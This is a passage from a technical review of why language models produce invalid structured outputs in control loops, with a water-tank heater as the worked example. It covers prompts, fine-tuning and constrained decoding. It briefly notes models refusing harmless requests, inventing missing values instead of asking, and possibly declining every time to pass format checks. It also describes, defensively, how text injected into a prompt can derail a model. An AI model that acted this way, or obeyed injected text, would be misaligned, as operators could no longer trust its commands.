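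Every prompt ended with the same instruction to return only one JSON object, but the wording of the judging criteria varied. The model fenced 188 of 306 replies (61%) under neutral criteria and 23 of 306 (8%) under strict criteria, which told it to pick a winner only if the winner's advantage was material. Fencing also varied with the texts being compared. Under neutral criteria, the model fenced 22 of 102 replies (22%) when the two texts were identical and 166 of 204 (81%) when they differed. So rewording a control loop's goal or changing its input data could change the format of the model's answers even if the formatting instruction stays the same.

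Usami and colleagues did not strip the fences, so it is unknown whether all 211 verdicts would have passed without them. When Verma stripped the fences from 681 failed answers, only 48.0% passed. Most of the rest had a text field over its length limit, a fault that the original parse error had hidden. A verdict with one field, or a tank command with two, has fewer places where a second fault could occur.

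Verma's totals mostly reflect one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. It put all 475 of its first attempts in code fences, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 never used them.

A parser that removes fences also has to handle unclosed ones. *LatentMD* (2026) examined these errors in nine models and found that nearly all occurred when the model nested one block inside another and closed only the inner one.

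### Wrong types and missing fields

Numbers appear in training text both with and without quotation marks, so `"heater_pct": "40"` is a plausible continuation. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found type errors in most of the models it tested on calls to software functions, including a large number from Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, on one set of Python functions. Verma recorded no type errors, but the validator in that study converted types automatically. It would have accepted `"40"` as 40, so we don't know from that study how often the models made this mistake.

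Missing fields become more likely as the schema grows. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test with unfamiliar software tools, GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times at a harder one. Each task involves many calls, so these counts don't give a failure rate per call. GPT-5 was also the only model that often got the call format wrong, which is a reason not to assume that a generally capable model will produce few invalid outputs.

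Other errors affect the structure of the whole answer. In *clem*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) tested models as booking assistants and found wrongly structured keys, missing fields, and several function calls where the contract allowed one. When asked for hints in Portuguese, the model in *Less Is More* also translated the field name `hints`. In Verma's study, GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of an answer in 29 of its 40 failures.

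A missing field produces an error, but an invented value may not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool use, cites a test in which users left out required information and models tended to invent plausible values instead of asking. If the tank's temperature reading dropped out of the prompt, the model could invent a temperature and issue a valid command based on it.

### Answers that never finish

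A model stops generating when it produces an end token or when its answer reaches a length limit. If the answer reaches the limit first, the JSON is cut off before its brackets are closed. *templar* analysed 409 answers from medical models on local hardware and could not parse 115 of them (28%), even after removing code fences and reasoning text. Of these, 78 failed because they were truncated. In another 17 the model had started its answer again, 17 had surplus closing brackets, and three had other syntax errors.

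These templates ran to thousands of tokens, so truncation would be rarer in a 16-token tank command. The service can also impose a limit. Four hosted models in the same study stopped after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens although the request set no limit, and only the stop reason showed that the answer had been cut off.

Repetition can turn a short answer into a long one. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model is more likely to repeat it. One answer in *templar* contained a list of 1,719 entries, only six of them distinct. Duplicates made up 5.0% of such entries in answers that parsed normally and 80.7% in answers that the researchers had to repair. We would expect this difference if repetition pushed answers over the length limit, but the correlation doesn't prove that it caused every truncation.

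Many models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer, and the parser discards that block. If the model never closes the block, the parser finds no command. One medical model did this in 2 of 22 answers, repeating itself until it ran out of tokens without writing an opening brace. In the crop experiments described earlier, Gui and colleagues in effect tested for this cause by switching reasoning off, and the untrained model's invalid answers disappeared.

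Timeouts can look like network faults. In *templar*, one hosted model had not answered after about 40 minutes and another timed out at both 3 and 30 minutes, yet both answered a trivial JSON request normally. The connection was working, so the size of the task was the more likely cause. If the trivial request also fails, as it would in an outage like the one in *Trace2Policy*, the builder can stop examining the prompt.

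### Refusals

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model may also refuse a harmless request that resembles one. A refusal is easy to recognise because it contains no command. Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, tested 12 models on reading questions and found that most invalid answers were JSON parse failures and only a small share were refusals. Those models are old, but refusals seem to have been rare in Verma's newer data too, where at most one of the 1,126 failed answers contained no JSON. Neither study used control prompts, and a prompt about pressure relief in a chemical plant might trigger refusals more often than a question about a Wikipedia article.

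### History, compression and versions

A loop that adds each cycle to the prompt gives the model its own past answers as examples, including any malformed ones. The growing history can also push the format instructions out of the model's context. The developer's notes in *Less Is More*, based on informal impressions from about 15 sessions, describe answers becoming repetitive after three to five rounds within a session, with a context of about 4,096 tokens. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that tool use gets worse when a model has to track state over many turns. Neither source separates format errors from poor answers.

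Removing the history can also hurt performance. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that open-weight models mostly did worse when the task was split among modules that could not see the full dialogue, and they suspect the missing context was the cause.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits on smaller hardware. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of every token, which could change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The model that produced the 211 fenced verdicts stored most of its weights in about four bits each. Usami and colleagues had no uncompressed copy to compare it with, so their result doesn't show whether compression was the cause.

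A new model version can have a fault that the old one didn't. On the same question set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never put an answer in a code fence, while fences accounted for 35 of Sonnet 5's 43 failures. The version change may not fully explain the difference, because Sonnet 5 doesn't accept a temperature of zero and so ran at a different setting. For six of the nine models in Verma's study, the service returned only a general model name, which doesn't identify a fixed version.

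The software around the model also changes. Chalamalasetti and colleagues could not get one component of an older booking system to work because a newer release of LangChain, a library that connects models to tools, required a different call format. After a change like this, the failure rate rises sharply even though the model is the same.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but answers can still vary. In *templar*, two consecutive calls with the same prompt produced 10,099 and 10,098 tokens. The first finished normally, and the second stopped with five braces unclosed.

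The usual explanation is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that this is incomplete, citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but a server groups requests from many users, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The tank's command could then depend on how many other people are using the service.

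A tiny shift from rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding won't displace an opening brace with a probability of 99.9%, but it might if a brace and a backtick are both near 50%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Longer answers contain more near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied on a set of competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 7 to 13 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, depending on the batch size, and at most 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write long reasoning. These figures don't directly measure variation in format, but they suggest that a short command without reasoning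 should vary less.

If the same prompt sometimes gives a valid answer and sometimes an invalid one, the builder can look for a point where two tokens were almost equally probable. Some services return the probability of each token, and the builder can start by checking the first token where the two answers differ.

### Learning a model's recurring errors

So far the builder has had to guess a cause and test it. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) presents an algorithm, PALLA, that automates part of this work. It relies on a given model's tendency to fail at a given task in a few repetitive ways.

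PALLA first samples many answers from the model without restriction. A checker, such as a compiler, separates the valid answers from the invalid ones and groups the invalid ones by error code. A second language model (GPT-5.4-mini in the experiments) reads examples from each group and writes prefix filters, which are short Python functions that check whether an unfinished answer already contains an error. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches some of the invalid samples and rejects almost none of the valid ones. It then samples again with the filters in place and looks for new errors, for three rounds in all.

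Kim and colleagues tested five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs in TypeScript, writing code in the compiler language MLIR, designing molecules, and summarising dialogues without leaking private data. For Qwen2.5-7B writing MLIR, PALLA learned 20 filters that together caught 74.2% of the invalid samples. The three most active filters caught 51.7%, and a single filter for three non-existent operators caught 35.0%. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few types, at least in these small models.

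The filters can also steer generation by stopping a bad answer early and starting again. In one TypeScript case, this raised the share of programs that compiled from 16.0% to 70.0%, a gain of 54 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a gain of "over 60%" for Qwen2.5-1.5B). Restarting increased token use by an average of 27% to 61% in the other three tasks, but Qwen2.5-1.5B needed about ten times as many tokens for TypeScript, and few control loops could allow enough time for that.

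Fixing one error can expose another. After the first round of filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one kind of syntax error fell from 260 to 7 in 500 programs, while references to undefined names rose from 23 to 51. Verma similarly found overlong fields under the fences. Both cases are reasons to count every class of error again after a repair.

A list of one model's known errors may be of little use for another model. The MLIR filters caught 69.4% of errors from the model they were based on, but only 24.4% of errors from other models. One TypeScript filter rejected any answer that began with whitespace. This worked well for Qwen2.5-1.5B because such answers were almost always empty, but Gemma3-12B often put a line break before a correct program, so the same filter would have rejected most of its correct answers.

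PALLA also needs many failures to learn from. Gemma3-12B's TypeScript compiled 95.0% of the time, which left only 25 bad samples, and the resulting filters caught 4.0% of the model's errors. If the tank's model failed once in 1,000 answers, collecting even 25 failures would take about three days. For a loop that rarely fails, sorting the failures by hand may be better.

### Text that disturbs the format

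Some failures come from data in the control prompt, such as operators' notes, messages from other systems, device names or passages from a manual. The model receives this data and the builder's instructions as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. Text from outside can therefore make the model answer in prose, change a field or write at great length. Its author may have intended this, but ordinary data can have the same effect, as the difference between identical and non-identical texts in the fenced-JSON study suggests.

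Hostile text that stays in the prompt can make the output invalid in every cycle until someone removes it. The invalid-output rate from a test with ordinary data doesn't predict these failures, because a particular message triggers them. In the log, they begin when that message enters the prompt and stop when it leaves. The builder can confirm the cause by replaying the saved prompts offline with the message replaced by a neutral placeholder.

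The surest defence is to keep free text out of the prompt. If the tank's loop needs the valve's repair status, ordinary code can supply it from a fixed list instead of passing on the technician's note. Where free text is unavoidable, the code can limit its length and the prompt can mark it as data. Usami and colleagues placed the texts to be judged between tags and told their models that these texts were untrusted data, but did not measure how much this helped.

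A reply with no errors can still do damage if it is long enough to use up the time the loop needs for its fallback. If the tank's model writes 50 tokens a second, a reply of 500 tokens takes the whole ten seconds. With a limit of 60 tokens, generation stops after 1.2 seconds, and the parser rejects the unfinished command with more than eight seconds left. A model that reasons before it answers needs a higher limit, which leaves less time for the fallback.

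## Writing the prompt

A better prompt can reduce errors such as code fences, wrong types and missing fields. Most builders start with the prompt because it takes minutes to change and works with any model, including one they can reach only through a company's service. The prompt also has to state the output contract, since the model can't follow a rule it isn't given. The prompts in Verma's study stated four rules that link one field to another, and every answer that reached those checks passed them. The prompts left out a fifth rule, about the form of certain identifiers. GPT-4o-mini completed all but one of its 70 runs, and in that one it used up its retries on the omitted rule.

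### Two prompts for the tank heater

Here is a poor prompt for the tank:

```
You are an expert operator of a water heating system. Keep the water
at a good temperature and be careful with the heater. The temperature
is 72. Think carefully and answer in JSON, for example
{"heater": 40, "valve": "open"}
```

The field names in its example are not the ones in the contract, so a model that copies it faithfully will have every command rejected. Here is a better prompt, as the loop's code would fill it in at 72 °C:

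```
You choose the heater level and valve position for a water tank every
10 seconds. Bring the water to the target temperature and hold it there.
```

COMMAND
heater_pct: whole number from 0 to 100, percent of full power
inlet_valve: "open" or "closed"

RULES
Highest heater_pct allowed now: 100 with the valve open, 20 with it closed.
If a reading is missing or impossible, return {"cannot_decide": true}.

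STATE
temperature: 72.0 °C (10 seconds ago: 71.8 °C)
target: 75.0 °C
valve: open, free to move
last command: {"heater_pct": 20, "inlet_valve": "open"}

EXAMPLES
60.0 °C, target 75.0 °C: {"heater_pct": 100, "inlet_valve": "open"}
80.0 °C, target 75.0 °C: {"heater_pct": 0, "inlet_valve": "open"}
temperature missing: {"cannot_decide": true}

OUTPUT
One JSON object. Start with { and write nothing after the last }.
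No code fence and no explanation.
```

The layout resembles a template in *ASK in the Dark* (2026), where small language models choose actions in simulated environments. That template has a role, a list of valid actions, rules, the current state, a few examples and a strict output format.

### Actions, units and bounds

The better prompt still lets the model write any number. The builder could instead offer a short menu, such as off, hold, warm and full, and have ordinary code convert these words to 0, 15, 40 and 100%. A menu prevents mistakes about units or range, and the code can drop any item that is impossible at the moment. But it is less precise than a number. At 88 °C the highest safe level is 65%, while the highest safe item on this menu is 40%. A menu is therefore suitable for a valve with two positions, but a number works better for a heater that needs fine adjustment.

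The prompt needs to give the unit and bounds beside each number. The simulated enclosure described earlier took heater levels from 0 to 1, while the tank takes 0 to 100. If a model writes 0.4 to mean 40%, the value would pass the tank's range check and the heater would run at 0.4% of full power. Asking for a whole number makes this mistake detectable.

The prompt also gives the limit that applies now, so the model doesn't have to work it out. An early version of the spacecraft study discussed below, Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, found that GPT-3.5 often made mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers. Their code therefore calculated the distance and direction to the target and put both into the prompt, and the model steered much better. (For this simple tank, the code could calculate the whole command: 90% brings the water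 from 72 to 75 °C in one step. A language model is worth considering only where no such formula exists.)

### The schema and its descriptions

A command with two fields can be described in two lines of text. For a larger command, the builder would normally supply the whole schema, which can include a written description of each field. The same rule can then appear in both the field's description and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the data.

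Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether category definitions work better in the schema or in the system prompt. Ten configurations of GPT and Claude models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so the models could learn what the names meant only from the definitions. Moving the definitions from the schema to the system prompt raised accuracy from 77% to 90% for GPT-4.1 and from 80% to 91% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. It made almost no difference for the other configurations.

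Contradictions between the system prompt and the schema did more damage. When the prompt had the right definitions but the schema had them swapped, GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53% to 7%. In the tank, a contradiction could arise if someone lowered the heater limit in the prompt but forgot to change it in the schema. It is safest to generate both texts from one file.

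*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on turning 995 emails into JSON under five prompting strategies. The choice of strategy affected the results more than model size did. The strategies that helped weaker models produce valid JSON also led to more wrong values. Most of the strategies also switched on the server's JSON enforcement, so the prompt's wording can't explain the whole effect.

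### Worked examples

An example shows the format more exactly than a description can, but the model may also copy the example's values. In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) asked a language model to tune two controllers for a set of four connected tanks. The format example in the prompt gave the controllers gains of 200 and 8, a ratio of 25 to 1. The model's proposals settled on ratios between 20 and 29 to 1, and Shu and colleagues at first thought this showed that the model understood the tanks. When they changed both example gains to 50, the ratios fell to between 1 and 4 to 1, and the average result improved.

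The single example in the poor tank prompt could likewise bias every command towards 40%. The better prompt has three examples with very different answers, each paired with a state that explains it. Examples may not help every model, though. In *CheeseBench* (2026), where language models attempt simulated rodent behaviour tests, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 30% of trials with examples and 47% with the default prompt. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only 15 trials per task.

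### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes its reasoning before its command can base the command on that reasoning. Lin added a required reasoning field before the answer field, and accuracy rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in all five configurations that had room to improve. A reasoning field placed after the answer could only justify a choice the model had already made.

In *CheeseBench*, however, step-by-step reasoning lowered success from 47% to 32%, and in the crop experiments described earlier it caused the untrained model's invalid answers. Reasoning also takes time and would need more than the tank's limit of 60 tokens. The better tank prompt leaves it out because the code has already done the difficult calculation. A prompt for a loop with a harder decision and a longer deadline might well include it.

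### A way to decline

A model that receives no temperature reading has to invent a command or break the format unless it has a permitted way to decline. `cannot_decide` is a valid answer that the code can pass straight to the fallback. The contract and the parser have to accept it too, and the builder should count it separately from invalid outputs, because a model could pass every format check by always declining.

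"No change" is a different action because it keeps the last command in force. Keeping the heater at 15% is harmless, but keeping it at 100% warms the water by another 3.4 °C. The tank prompt has no separate word for "no change", so the model must repeat the last values, which the validator can then check against the new state.

### How much history to include

The better prompt contains the previous temperature and the last command, but no older history. In this tank, the next temperature depends only on the present one and the new command, so a longer record would mostly add tokens. Shorter histories also tended to give better results in *CheeseBench*.

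A history of past attempts helps, however, when it contains information that the present state lacks. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a model that chooses which experiment to run next. It did worst with no history, better with the last round and best with the full log. Without the log, it sometimes repeated directions it had already tried. A model controlling a heating system that takes half an hour to respond would similarly need a record of its recent commands.

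The code should build the history from accepted commands, not the model's raw answers, however long the history is. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues noticed that when GPT-3.5 got its first function call wrong, its later calls tended to fail too. They put a correct, hand-written first answer into the history, and the failure rate fell from 30.0% to 16.7%. Adding a second hand-written answer later in the flight lowered it to 15.8%. But the model also copied the action in the first answer and kept accelerating straight at its target when it should have turned.

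### The spacecraft study

The later version of this work by Carrasco and colleagues gives the fullest comparison of prompting and fine-tuning in a control loop. Their agent flies a spacecraft in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics, and tries to get as close as possible to a second craft that may flee. At each step the model receives the positions and velocities of both craft and must call a function with a thrust direction for each of three axes, such as forward, left and up. An error in the call ends the run or freezes the agent, and either outcome counts as a failure.

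The improved prompt asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and then call the function. It included one worked example with an earlier state, a few sentences of reasoning about each axis, and a correct call. The code also calculated the direction of the craft's motion relative to its target.

The researchers recorded a person playing the game to get data for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). One recording gave 314 pairs of states and actions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on flights by a simple rule-based bot instead.

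| Set-up in Carrasco and colleagues | Failure rate | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, baseline prompt, four scenarios | 37.5% | 269 to 330 m |
| GPT-3.5, worked example and reasoning, four scenarios | 0% | 15 to 22 m |
| GPT-3.5, before fine-tuning | 36.8% | 200 m |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on one human flight | 0.0% | 266 m |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on two flights with adjusted settings | 0.2% | 160 m |
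| Llama 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 9.09% | 141 m |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 10 bot flights | 0% | 52 m |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 50 bot flights | 0% | 30 m |

The failure rates are hard to interpret because the study doesn't give the number of runs. A rate of 37.5% would fit 3 failures in 8 runs, which might be two runs in each of the four scenarios, and 9.09% would fit 1 in 11. If the improved prompt also had eight runs, its 0% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. If the new prompt made no difference, all three failures would still fall among the old prompt's runs by chance one time in ten. The 0.2% rate would require at least 400 runs in a game that can't run faster than real time, so that row may count single calls instead of runs.

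The distances are more convincing. The improved prompt brought the craft far closer on average in all four scenarios, although the study can't show whether the example, the reasoning or the extra calculation accounts for most of the improvement.

The response times for GPT-3.5 are unreliable. The study's column of best response times for the baseline and fine-tuned versions has the same five numbers as its column of best game scores. Putting distance, speed and fuel into the scoring formula gives nearly these values, so they must be scores, and the averages beside them may be scores too. The figures for Llama don't have this problem. Fine-tuning cut its average response time from 8.6 seconds to about 3.4. In the tank's ten-second cycle, the time left for checks and a fallback would rise from 1.4 to 6.6 seconds.

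Both models are several generations old. Even without either remedy, a current model would probably make far fewer errors in such a simple call, so the study is more useful for comparing the methods than for its error rates.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a single flight taught it the call format and removed its call errors, but left the craft further from its target, at 266 metres instead of 200. This was partly because the training prompt advised accelerating towards the other craft, which made the agent overshoot.

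More and better data fixed much of this for Llama. It came within 29 metres on average with 25 flights and 30 metres with 50, closer than the 36 metres averaged by the bot it had learned from. GPT-3.5 averaged 22 metres in the same scenario with the improved prompt alone, but the two models differ too much for a fair comparison.

A prompt is quick to change, but long examples and written reasoning slow every cycle. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer briefly, but the builder needs training data and has to repeat the process when the contract or the model changes. Limited data may not be enough to teach every action. Carrasco and colleagues found it very difficult to teach GPT-3.5 the action "none" from the few recordings they had, and added it only for Llama.

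A model trained to follow a format may not follow it in a new environment. The trained crop models described earlier almost always followed the format in their own simulator, but one of them usually failed to in a different one. For a command as short as the tank's, it makes sense to start with the prompt and fine-tune only if the measured rate of invalid outputs or the response time is still too high.

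### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

A builder who improves a prompt by hand reads the failures, changes the wording and tests again. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes AloLab, a program that automates this cycle. AloLab sends a set of problems to the target model, and ordinary code checks whether each answer is valid JSON and whether it is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the successes and failures and rewrites the system prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps whichever prompt did best on a separate set of problems.

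The test used mathematics problems because their answers are easy to check. The model had to return a JSON object with its reasoning and its answer, and an answer counted as usable only if it was correct and valid. The starting prompt was three sentences for the easier problems and five for the harder ones. It asked for the two fields but didn't mention code fences.

| Model | School problems, starting prompt | School problems, AloLab | Harder problems, starting prompt | Harder problems, AloLab |
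|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% | 8.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% | 0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% | 0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% | not tested | not tested |

On the school problems, a parser that strips code fences would probably have raised the scores from zero as much as AloLab did. Gemma and GPT-4o had put every answer in a code fence, and AloLab mainly added an instruction not to. When Galeone and colleagues scored the answers regardless of format, the starting prompt already gave 88.4% and 95.7% correct, slightly more than AloLab's usable share.

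Llama's errors on the harder problems came from writing fractions and roots in LaTeX, which uses many backslashes, and a stray backslash makes JSON invalid. AloLab's new prompt specified plain forms such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, and valid answers rose from 47.4% to 77.9% in the paper's example. Builders can likewise choose values for control commands that need no special characters.

The method isn't fully reliable. One of the five AloLab runs for Qwen on school problems went wrong at the first rewrite and ended no better than the starting prompt. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku did the rewriting, Llama's average on the school problems dropped from 84% to 61%, and three of five runs stayed below 50%. Five runs for one model took 5,000 to 10,000 requests, which a simulated tank could easily supply. For a control loop, the program would also need to score the quality of the commands, or it might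 settle on a prompt that produces valid JSON but poor heating commands.

### Why a prompt cannot guarantee a format

A prompt affects the output only by changing the probabilities of tokens. At each step the model gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so it is never zero, even for tokens that break the format. Suppose the only realistic first tokens are an opening brace and a backtick, and the brace's score is higher by 2. The backtick then has a probability of 12%. If a better prompt widens the gap to 8, the probability falls to 0.034%, which is still about three fenced commands a day for the tank. Some software discards the least likely tokens before it picks one, but it does so without checking whether they fit the format.

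Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but does not rule out malformed output, because the highest-scoring token may still be a backtick in some state that nobody tested.

Verma's results show that forbidding a formatting error in the prompt can do little to prevent it. The prompts explicitly forbade code fences, but Claude Haiku 4.5 put them around every one of its first attempts. A stricter version required a brace as the first character and warned that the system would reject anything else, and a third version gave a right and a wrong example. Counting retries, the share of fenced answers on one set of questions was 49% with the original prompt, 34% with the strict one and 25% with the examples. Verma draws no conclusion about which is best because the new versions ran later and on fewer questions, but the share didn't come close to zero with either. Newer models can do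 much better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9 of 255 attempts (3.5%), mostly on a demanding pattern for identifiers that a tank command wouldn't need.

### A prompt followed in form only

A model can match the required format perfectly and still fail to follow the rest of the prompt. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take customers' orders. With a prompt alone, GPT-OSS 120B matched the schema every time, but only 83% of its orders were right.

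*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a clearer case of models ignoring instructions. The study had two small models drive a simulated car on a highway. The prompt gave the car's speed and the time to collision in each of three lanes, listed five numbered actions, and asked for one digit from 0 to 4. It also told the models to put safety first and to drive at about 30 metres per second when that was safe.

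In the highway-fast scenario, Gemma3-12B finished 94% of its 100 episodes without a collision. Its speed score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (20 metres per second or less) to 1 (30 or more), so it averaged about 20.5 metres per second. A conventional program trained by trial and error avoided collisions in 79% of episodes at about 26.4 metres per second. The 94% also overstates Gemma's ability to avoid collisions, because in this simulator the other cars soon leave a slow car behind, and it then has few cars near it to collide with.

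The prompt was partly responsible, since it also allowed the model to slow down when unsure, but that can't explain every choice. One rule was to prefer a lane change if a collision was less than two seconds away in the current lane and more than three seconds away in a neighbouring one. Anvar and colleagues describe a state with a collision one second away in the current lane and four seconds away in the right-hand lane, in which both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B chose to slow down.

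Slowing down was one of the five permitted actions, so a validator that checked only the digit would have accepted it. Rasheed and colleagues recommend logging the prompt, the evidence and the decision together, which makes an ignored instruction easy to spot afterwards. A builder can also check for ignored instructions before deployment by writing, for each rule, a few test states in which only one action obeys the rule.

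## Restricting generation to valid outputs

Constrained decoding can rule out a stray backtick, which a prompt can only make unlikely. Before picking each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid command and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This requires access to the model's token scores, so the builder has to run the model locally or use a provider that offers constrained decoding.

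### One token at a time

A program called a grammar engine first compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state corresponds to a position in the command, such as the point just before the heater level. During generation, the engine looks up the current state $q$ and finds $V(q)$, the set of tokens after which a valid command is still possible. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, the new probability is

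$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in V(q)} P(u)} & \text{if } v \in V(q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. The software then picks a token as usual, and the engine moves to the state that token leads to.

Here are five of these steps for the tank command, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Model's likely next tokens | After blocking |
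|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` 88%, a backtick 12% | `{` 100% |
| `{"heater_pct": ` | `40` 60%, `35` 25%, `"` 10%, `140` 5% | `40` 71%, `35` 29% |
| `{"heater_pct": 40` | `,` 97%, `.` 2%, `0` 1% | `,` 100% |
| `{"heater_pct": 40, "inlet_valve": "` | `open` 90%, `closed` 7%, `half` 3% | `open` 93%, `closed` 7% |
| The whole command | end token 80%, line break 20% | end token 100% |

In the third row, the engine blocks `0` because it would turn 40 into 400. In the last row, the end token is the only option because the command is complete. At every earlier step the engine blocks the end token, so the model can't stop halfway.

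This automaton leaves out the 20% heater limit for a closed valve. If the builder adds it, `closed` becomes impossible after 40, and the fourth row gives `open` a probability of 100%. A model that was about to close the valve would then open it. Putting the valve field first avoids this particular problem, because the valve position then limits the heater level.

### Automata and grammars

The automaton in this example is a finite automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines one by its states, its alphabet, its rules for moving between states, its starting state, and the accepting states in which the text may end. Its only memory is its current state. That is enough to handle the tank's two fields, with their two valve positions and whole numbers from 0 to 100. It is also enough to enforce the 20%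 rule if the automaton has separate states for heater levels up to 20 and above 20.

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to an unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for every level, but a context-free grammar can, because its rules may refer to themselves and the engine keeps a stack of the brackets still open. A builder would need a context-free grammar for a plan whose steps may contain further steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives a similar example, a screen layout whose elements can contain other elements. Among the open-source engines, Outlines uses finite automata, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars.

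Arithmetic rules are awkward to enforce with both. To enforce Rosenthal's rule that the column's top purity target must exceed the bottom one, an automaton would need a separate state for every value the first target can take. After generation, one line of ordinary code can compare the two numbers.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars describe sequences of characters, but models generate tokens, which can each contain several characters. One token may contain both the quotation mark and the brace that end the tank command. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by permitting a token only if the automaton can read all of its text. This rule would block a token that combined the final brace with a line break, even though the brace alone is correct.

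The same text can also be split into tokens in several ways. The number 100 might be one token, or `10` and `0`, or three separate digits. Models are trained mostly on the standard split, so a mask that leads a model to use an unusual one can affect what it generates next.

Speed is also a problem because a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens and the engine has to check all of them at every step. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), XGrammar saves time by separating tokens whose validity depends on the wider context from the rest, and by computing masks in advance.

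The method assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, fill in several positions at once. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number, where "1." and ".1" are both valid but a model choosing each position separately could write "..". Their algorithm samples all positions jointly under the automaton. On a test of function calls, it raised one diffusion model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% and added less than 5% to the running time.

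### What is guaranteed

Constrained decoding guarantees that an output fits the schema if the engine enforces the whole schema and generation reaches the end token, but either condition can fail.

Generation may hit its length limit before the output is complete. Blocking tokens can't prevent this if the grammar allows endless text, such as any number of spaces or digits. In OpenAI developer forum threads active in October 2026, users complain of endless line breaks in structured outputs. A grammar that allows only short commands can avoid the problem. If the tank's grammar fixes the spacing, its longest valid command has 44 characters and therefore at most 44 tokens, which fits within the 60-token limit set earlier.

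OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warn that a refusal or a length limit can produce an output that doesn't match the schema. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with the status code for success, so the loop has to check the stop reason before it parses the text. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of words from a fixed list, so `"open"` could arrive as `"Open"` with no error.

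| What goes wrong | What the loop receives | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit reached | An unfinished command | Bound the grammar and set the limit above its longest output |
| Refusal | A message instead of a command | Check the stop reason before parsing |
| Unsupported schema feature | An error, or a command that ignores the feature | Test the schema with bad values before the loop starts |
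| Schema too slow to compile | An error or a late answer | Compile before the loop starts |
| Changed capitalisation | A word that isn't on the list | Compare words without regard to case |
| Server or network timeout | Nothing | Have a fallback ready |

### How much of a schema do engines enforce?

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,558 real schemas from function calls, software configurations and public code repositories. It compared four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the grammar module of llama.cpp) with OpenAI's and Google's services. The open-source engines all ran a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with one attempt per schema and a limit of 40 seconds each for compiling and generating.

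The study distinguishes declared coverage, the share of schemas an engine accepts, from empirical coverage, the share for which it produced a valid output. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how often an engine will produce valid output for a schema it has accepted. The table covers the function-call schemas, which most resemble control commands, and a set of large schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

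| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
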